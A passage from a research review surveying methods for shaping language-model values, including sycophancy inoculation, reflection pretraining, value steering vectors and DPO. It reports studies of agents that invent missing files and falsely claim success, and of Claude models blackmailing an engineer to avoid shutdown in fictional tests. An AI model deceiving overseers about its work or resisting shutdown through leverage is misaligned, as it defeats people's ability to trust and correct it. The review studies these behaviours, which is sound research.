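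Copying activations from the sycophantic model into the others raised sycophancy to 5% in the inoculated model and 3% in the CRT model. It also raised sycophancy in the untrained model, so the experiment was not very informative.

The group describes inoculation as a gate on the behavior and CRT as a broader rewrite, but notes that it hasn't identified the circuits involved. Tan and colleagues' results in larger models fit the gate description, since various system prompts could still bring out broad misalignment after inoculation. One was "You write insecure code", which didn't appear in training and doesn't ask for bad behavior in general. Tan and colleagues also argue that the educational version of the insecure-code data acts as a form of inoculation. This would explain why Dubiński and colleagues found that a model trained on that data became misaligned when prompts mentioned educational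 purposes. The evidence that CRT produces a broader rewrite is much weaker, because it comes from this one experiment.

That experiment used one model, one random seed, one synthetic arithmetic task and a compressed form of LoRA training. The reported error margins reflect variation between prompts, so they don't show how much the results would change if the group repeated the training. The contrast between 97.4% and 37.4% is large enough to be worth following up, but a different set of reflections could change both the resistance and the contrarian answers. A fairer comparison would also apply CRT to the original model before training it on the sycophancy data, or include a CRT model that disputes correct users as often as the inoculated model does.

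### Reflections on pretraining documents

A related method adds reflections to a model's pretraining text, on a much larger scale. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had another model, guided by a constitution, write short first-person comments on about 10% of the pretraining documents. Half of the text it commented on was harmful and half harmless. Each comment reacts to the part of the document before it. After pretraining, all models received the same fine-tuning on conversations written in the voice of the intended assistant.

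One version of the method closely resembles CRT. It adds the comments only in the last stage of pretraining and computes the loss only on them, with the documents as context. In a 3-billion-parameter model, this barely improved the model's ability to pick the one option out of four that complies with the constitution, and it didn't reduce risky choices in moral dilemmas that differed from the training data. But it made the model more resistant to jailbreaks, and by a larger margin than a version with comments throughout pretraining did.

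The version with comments from the start had a much larger effect on values than the late version. It made risky choices in the dilemmas 19 percentage points less often, and its accuracy on the harder constitution questions was 14 points higher. The choice of loss and the comments' point of view also seemed to matter. In a smaller model with comments from the start, dropping the loss on harmful documents while keeping it on the comments left constitution scores close to those of ordinary pretraining, as did writing the comments in the third person.

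These results are a reason for caution about CRT, which also trains on reflections alone and late in a model's development, but they don't contradict it. The comments are about other people's documents, whereas CRT's reflections are about what the model itself has just done or is about to do. The models tested are also far smaller than Haiku 4.5. Minder and colleagues measured values by the probabilities the models gave to fixed options, because the models often hedged or refused when writing freely.

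CRT also differs in that it starts from a finished assistant. In the pretraining experiments, the early comments reduced risky choices only if the later conversations expressed the same character. Minder and colleagues use the term persona binding for this requirement that fine-tuning connect the assistant to the character that wrote the comments. CRT may avoid the requirement because its reflections are already the assistant's own turns.

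The pretraining study also tested whether the changes last by training the finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. The success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. This happened whether or not pretraining had included comments. Scores on values fell too, although the models with comments from the start kept their lead. Mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples largely prevented the damage. The Anthropic team reports no comparable test of CRT, so developers using it would have to check whether the honesty gains survive later fine-tuning, and might need to keep some reflections in that training data.

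## Named values as directions, and how far value training spreads

CRT gives the model twenty principles for each reflection, so its results can't show how training on one principle affects the others. Other researchers study values one at a time, either by finding a direction for each value and using it to edit a running model, or by training a model on one value and measuring what else changes.

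### Two lists of values

These studies take their values from published lists. Several teams use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which names ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. A refined version has 19. The theory arranges the values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. It describes what people care about and makes no claim about which values are good. Psychologists measure a person's priorities with a questionnaire.

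The other list comes from a developer, Anthropic. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) drew 66 values from the company's *Claude's Constitution*, such as pointing out obvious flaws even when everyone else approves, and giving useful medical information instead of only referring the user to a doctor. The researchers left out most principles about extreme risks because models refused to write the bad examples that the method needs, so the results mainly concern everyday conduct.

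### The smallest sufficient push

A value direction can easily represent a topic instead of the value. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, asked GPT-4o to write texts for and against "security" and found that the favorable ones often mentioned digital or financial matters, while the others hardly did. In their method, ConVA, GPT-4o writes a text that expresses the value, then rewrites it to express the opposite while keeping the situation and sentence structure. This raised the number of words shared between the two sets' 25 most frequent from 3 to 17. A hundred such pairs were enough for each value.

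Jin and colleagues then train a linear probe at each layer. It estimates the probability that an activation h expresses the value as sigmoid(wᵀh + b), and the value vector is v = w/‖w‖. Ordinary steering adds the same amount of the vector everywhere. ConVA adds only as much as it takes to raise the probe's estimate to a chosen level P₀:

h′ = h + εv, with ε = (log(P₀/(1 − P₀)) − wᵀh − b) / ‖w‖

If the estimate is already high enough, ε is zero. Suppose w = (3, 4), b = −2 and h = (0.2, 0.1). The probe's score is 0.6 + 0.4 − 2 = −1, which corresponds to a probability of 27%. A probability of 90% requires a score of about 2.2, so ε = (2.2 + 1)/5 = 0.64, and adding 0.64 × (0.6, 0.8) gives h′ ≈ (0.58, 0.61). ConVA repeats this at every token position in most layers where the probe is accurate. A separate classifier turns the edit off when the user's question is unrelated to the value.

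Three people judged answers from Llama 2 7B Chat to 100 questions. They found the intended value in 79–87% of answers with ConVA, 47–52% with mean-difference steering and 30–43% with a prompt stating that the model held the value. They rated at least 99% of ConVA's answers as fluent, compared with about 86% for mean-difference steering. ConVA still worked when the model was prompted to play someone who rejects the value. It also did better than a fine-tuned model, but that model was trained on a different dataset, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

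The smallest edit that satisfies a probe can still disrupt the model severely. Without the gate, accuracy on four MMLU subjects unrelated to the values fell from 47.6% to 27.2%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. With the gate, it was 45.5%. ConVA therefore preserves the model's knowledge mostly by not applying the edit to unrelated questions. The test doesn't measure how much ability the model loses on questions that do involve the value, where the edit is active.

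### Value heads

An edit might do less damage if it changes fewer components. In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for values in individual attention heads, the units that work in parallel inside an attention module. They trained probes on each head's output to detect harmlessness, honesty, helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In Qwen3-8B, the probes reached 80% accuracy on any of the first four in fewer than 3% of heads.

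To test whether a model depends on these heads, they almost silenced the top 15% for each value. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of honest answers fell from 61% to 14%, and the share of helpful ones from 85% to 34%. Doing the same to an equal number of random heads lowered them to 41% and 77%. The chosen heads clearly matter more than others, although the drop in honesty with random heads was still over two fifths as large. Complexity and verbosity barely depended on the heads chosen for them.

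Strengthening the heads had a much smaller effect. Ma and colleagues computed a mean difference for each head and added it while the model ran. Honest answers rose from 61% to 64% in Llama, from 68% to 73% in Qwen3-8B and from 62% to 69% in Yi-1.5-9B. Harmlessness rose by at most three points and fell by one in Qwen. So a model can depend on certain heads for a value even when strengthening them isn't an effective way to increase that value.

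Pushing several values at once can also improve one while worsening another. On questions from one dataset, Qwen3-8B's honesty rose from 74% to 82% and its harmlessness fell from 70% to 66%, although with 200 questions a four-point change could be chance. Ma and colleagues prove that a weighted combination of edits improves every value, assuming the values hardly interfere with each other. They also found a few shared heads in which the honesty and harmlessness directions partly oppose each other.

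They report that their edit beat two methods that train a model for several values together. On Llama 3.2 3B, the edit produced 54% harmless, 63% honest and 65% helpful answers, while the trained models reached at most 45%, 57% and 60% on those measures. But they gave the trained models only one update step, so the result is weak evidence of what normal training could achieve.

### Steering against preference training

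*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) offers a fairer comparison, because its steering vectors and DPO training pairs were built from the same contrasting answers. Poole and Jahanbakhsh wanted to adapt advice to a user's priorities. They used questionnaire results from 152 people and invented dilemmas, such as a choice between loyalty to a tradition and personal freedom. For each dilemma, the code picks two relevant values that matter most to the user. It then either adds the two steering vectors to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or attaches two LoRA adapters, each trained with DPO on one value.

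A language model rated how strongly each answer expressed each relevant value. The match in the table is the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's priorities, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Another model scored each answer's reasoning from 1 to 5.

| Method | Match with the user's values | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Prompt with the relevant values | 0.37 | 3.81 |
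| Steering | 0.34 | 3.46 |
| DPO adapters | 0.38 | 3.70 |
| Steering and prompt | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| DPO adapters and prompt | 0.52 | 3.41 |

DPO did better than steering on both measures, with or without the prompt. But the prompt alone matched the user's values about as well as DPO alone and harmed reasoning less. Training was therefore most useful when added to a prompt.

The model that scored reasoning may have overstated the loss. Human raters gave the combination of DPO and prompt 3.88, close to the 4.10 they gave the unmodified model, but they did not rate the steered answers. They also noticed only a small change in values, with the prompt raising their ratings of the targeted values from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale.

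Every method worked least well for users who put power, achievement or wealth first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these priorities conflict with the caution and concern for others that models learn in normal alignment training. If they are right, a value direction is easiest to use when that training already favors the value.

### An honesty direction in agents

The experiments so far measure what a model says about a dilemma. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, tested an honesty direction on what an agent does. They gave Qwen3-14B tasks it could not properly complete, for example because a tool was broken or a file was missing. An honest agent reports the problem, but a deceptive one might invent the file and claim success, although nobody told it to deceive.

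Their method has three steps:

1. For each training run, average the activations from all steps before the one that reveals whether the agent will be honest.
2. Train a detector on these averages, and subtract the deceptive mean from the honest mean to get a direction at each layer.
3. When the detector flags a new run, add the direction at every layer as the agent continues.

They tested this on 500 runs, half of which ended in deception without the edit. The detector flagged 264 of them. Of the 216 flagged runs that would have been deceptive, 121 became honest, 88 stayed deceptive and 7 ended in invalid output. Of the 48 that would have been honest, 13 became deceptive. Across all 500 runs, the share of deceptive outcomes fell from 50% to 27%.

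This edit applies only at run time and leaves the weights unchanged, so without it the model would deceive as often as before. CRT and training against probes both change the weights, so their gains in honesty don't depend on a run-time edit. It is unknown whether training with this direction would produce a lasting gain.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Li and colleagues chose the steering strength that gave the most honest outcomes on the test runs, which probably inflates the result a little. They compared steered runs with unsteered ones, not with runs steered along a random direction. Because the agent could not properly complete any of the tasks, an edit that made it report failure more often would look like honesty. A test with tasks the agent can complete would show whether steering also makes it deny its successes.

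Early intervention would also be difficult. After an agent's first step, the detectors performed close to chance, with an average AUROC of 0.51. The average reached 0.80 after ten steps.

### Which values move together

A lasting change requires training, and training on one value may change others. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which training models to be warmer also made them more sycophantic and less accurate. To measure such side effects systematically, they trained four base models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from Qwen3, on one value at a time.

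For ordinary fine-tuning, they generated about 5,000 prompts per value and kept answers that followed the value. For DPO, they searched public datasets for 4,000 pairs of answers per value in which one answer followed the value clearly better than the other. They fine-tuned separate models for all 66 values, but only 49 had enough pairs for DPO, so the main analysis covers how training on each of those 49 values affected all 66.

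The test consists of 11,188 dilemmas in which two values recommend different actions. Let a be a model's average score for following some value before training and a′ its score after training on another. The spread from the trained value to the measured one is

G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the score rises, and G = (a′ − a)/a if it falls

If training on honest feedback raises a model's score for calibrated uncertainty from 0.6 to 0.8, then G = 0.5, because training has closed half of the gap between 0.6 and 1. If the score falls from 0.6 to 0.3, then G = −0.5.

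Liu and colleagues then asked whether anyone could have predicted G before training. They represented each value as a vector in five ways:

- an embedding of its written description (a vector that a separate model computes from the text);
- the average difference between embeddings of answers that follow the value and answers that violate it;
- a persona vector computed from the same kinds of answers;
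- the direction in which a DPO step on such answers would push the activations;
- the difference in weights between two small fine-tunes, one on each kind of answer.

If two values have similar vectors, training on one should raise the other. Across all pairs of values, the rank correlation between similarity and G was 0.05 when similarity was measured from written descriptions and 0.45 with the best methods, which use activations. Embeddings of example answers fell between the two. So the way the model represents acting on two values predicts how training on one affects the other better than the values' wording does.

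A correlation of 0.45 explains only about 20% of the variation in how far training on one value spreads to others. One reason the correlation cannot reach 1 is that similarity is symmetric and spread is not. For example, training on honesty may affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty. But this asymmetry alone would allow a correlation of up to about 0.89. A developer could use the vectors to decide which side effects to test for first, but would still have to run the tests.

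The prediction also doesn't show that training works by moving activations along these vectors, since Grant and colleagues' model became evil even without a gradient along its evil vector. Two values may have similar vectors and move together because both reflect something else the model has learned.

The pattern of similarities was much the same in all four models, with an average correlation of 0.84 between them. Liu and colleagues therefore used another Olmo model to sort 266 values from real conversations with Claude into four groups: support for the user's relationships and growth, rigor, care for society, and integrity. In their training results, values in the same group tended to have similar effects. The grouping scored 2.6 standard deviations above a random one, compared with 1.0 and 1.6 for two existing schemes.

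### Training on six values at once

A real constitution contains many values, so Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with DPO on 64 sets of six values. They call a set coherent if its values have similar persona vectors on average. To test robustness, they inserted into the conversation a reply that violated the trained values, as if the model had written it, and then added a neutral message from the user. A robust model goes back to following the trained values instead of continuing to violate them.

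Models trained on more coherent sets of values were more robust, with a rank correlation of 0.43. When the researchers measured coherence from written descriptions, the correlation was 0.12, which could be due to chance. The robustness score counts only cases where the model followed its values before the inserted reply, so differences in how easy the sets are to learn don't fully explain the result.

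The finding may still have a simple explanation, since six similar values give the model more examples of nearly the same behavior than six different values would. It is also hard to turn into advice. Developers include both candor and kindness, for example, because neither is enough alone. They could instead use the persona vectors to find where a constitution needs more training data or clearer rules for conflicts.

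### From a questionnaire to conduct

Questionnaires are an easy way to check whether value training has worked, but a model's answers may not match its behavior. The answers are also unstable. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, describe how models can switch between opposing views after small changes in wording.

In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained models on questionnaire ratings. They wrote 594 statements that express Schwartz's ten values and had three models rate each statement from 1 to 6. To weaken a value, they changed its ratings to 1, kept the model's own ratings for the other nine values, and trained a LoRA adapter on the edited ratings. On new statements, ratings of the targeted value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points, and ratings of the other values changed by 0.2 to 0.6 points.

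They then tested the models on Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly in a personal conflict. GPT-4o had labeled each post with the main value at stake and the verdict that someone with little regard for that value would give. The score measures how far the model's probabilities shift toward that verdict. It adds the verdict's gain to the opposite verdict's loss, so a score of 18.5 corresponds to a shift of about nine percentage points. For comparison, Nie and colleagues also applied DPO and steering, using the same statements and opposites written by a language model.

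| Model | Questionnaire training | DPO | Steering, better of two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 5.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | −3.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

DPO failed here but succeeded in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiment, where both the training data and the test responses consisted of advice. Here, DPO trained the model on statements about values, but the Reddit test required verdicts. Questionnaire training may have had an advantage because it teaches the model to give short judgments, as the Reddit test requires.

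Training lowered the questionnaire ratings for conformity, but the verdicts moved slightly the wrong way in all three models. Nie and colleagues noticed that most of the conformity statements were about following rules or holding back, while statements about other values more often described active choices. After they rewrote the conformity statements to describe actions, the scores rose from between −3.6 and −2.4 to between 2.0 and 3.6. Rewriting the universalism statements in the opposite way changed Qwen's score from 14.6 to −11.8. The value and the target rating were the same in both versions, so low ratings on a questionnaire are poor evidence that a model will act on the value less.

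The verdicts are still opinions about other people's conduct. In a closer test of behavior, the models played text adventures that award points for achievements and record unethical acts. Weakening the value of achievement lowered the game scores of all three models by 3 to 10 points and slightly reduced their violations. Weakening power had mixed effects, perhaps because the statements describe legitimate authority and wealth while the games record harmful power-seeking. The training carried over best when a value had nearly the same meaning in the questionnaire and the game.

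### When alignment training carries over

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports similar limits in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The update summarizes experience rather than reporting an experiment, but it comes from people who can examine both the training and the resulting models.

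Other work at Anthropic shows that the choice of training data can greatly affect how far value training spreads. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop earlier Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on cases similar to these dilemmas improved scores on them but not the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

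Kutasov and colleagues had more success training on conversations in which the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. These conversations resemble the test much less, because the model itself has nothing to gain or lose. They produced the same improvement with a 28th of the training text, and the model also did better on a broader alignment assessment. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, neither of which resembled the test, cut misbehavior by more than a factor of three. The team attributes these results to the data teaching the model how to reason about ethics instead of which answer to give.

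Earlier training can also change how value training spreads. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a list of intended behaviors before the usual alignment fine-tuning. Models given identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which list the documents had discussed. A developer who measures how one value affects the others in a model would therefore have to repeat the measurement after changing the earlier training, even though the four base models in Liu and colleagues' study represented values in similar ways.
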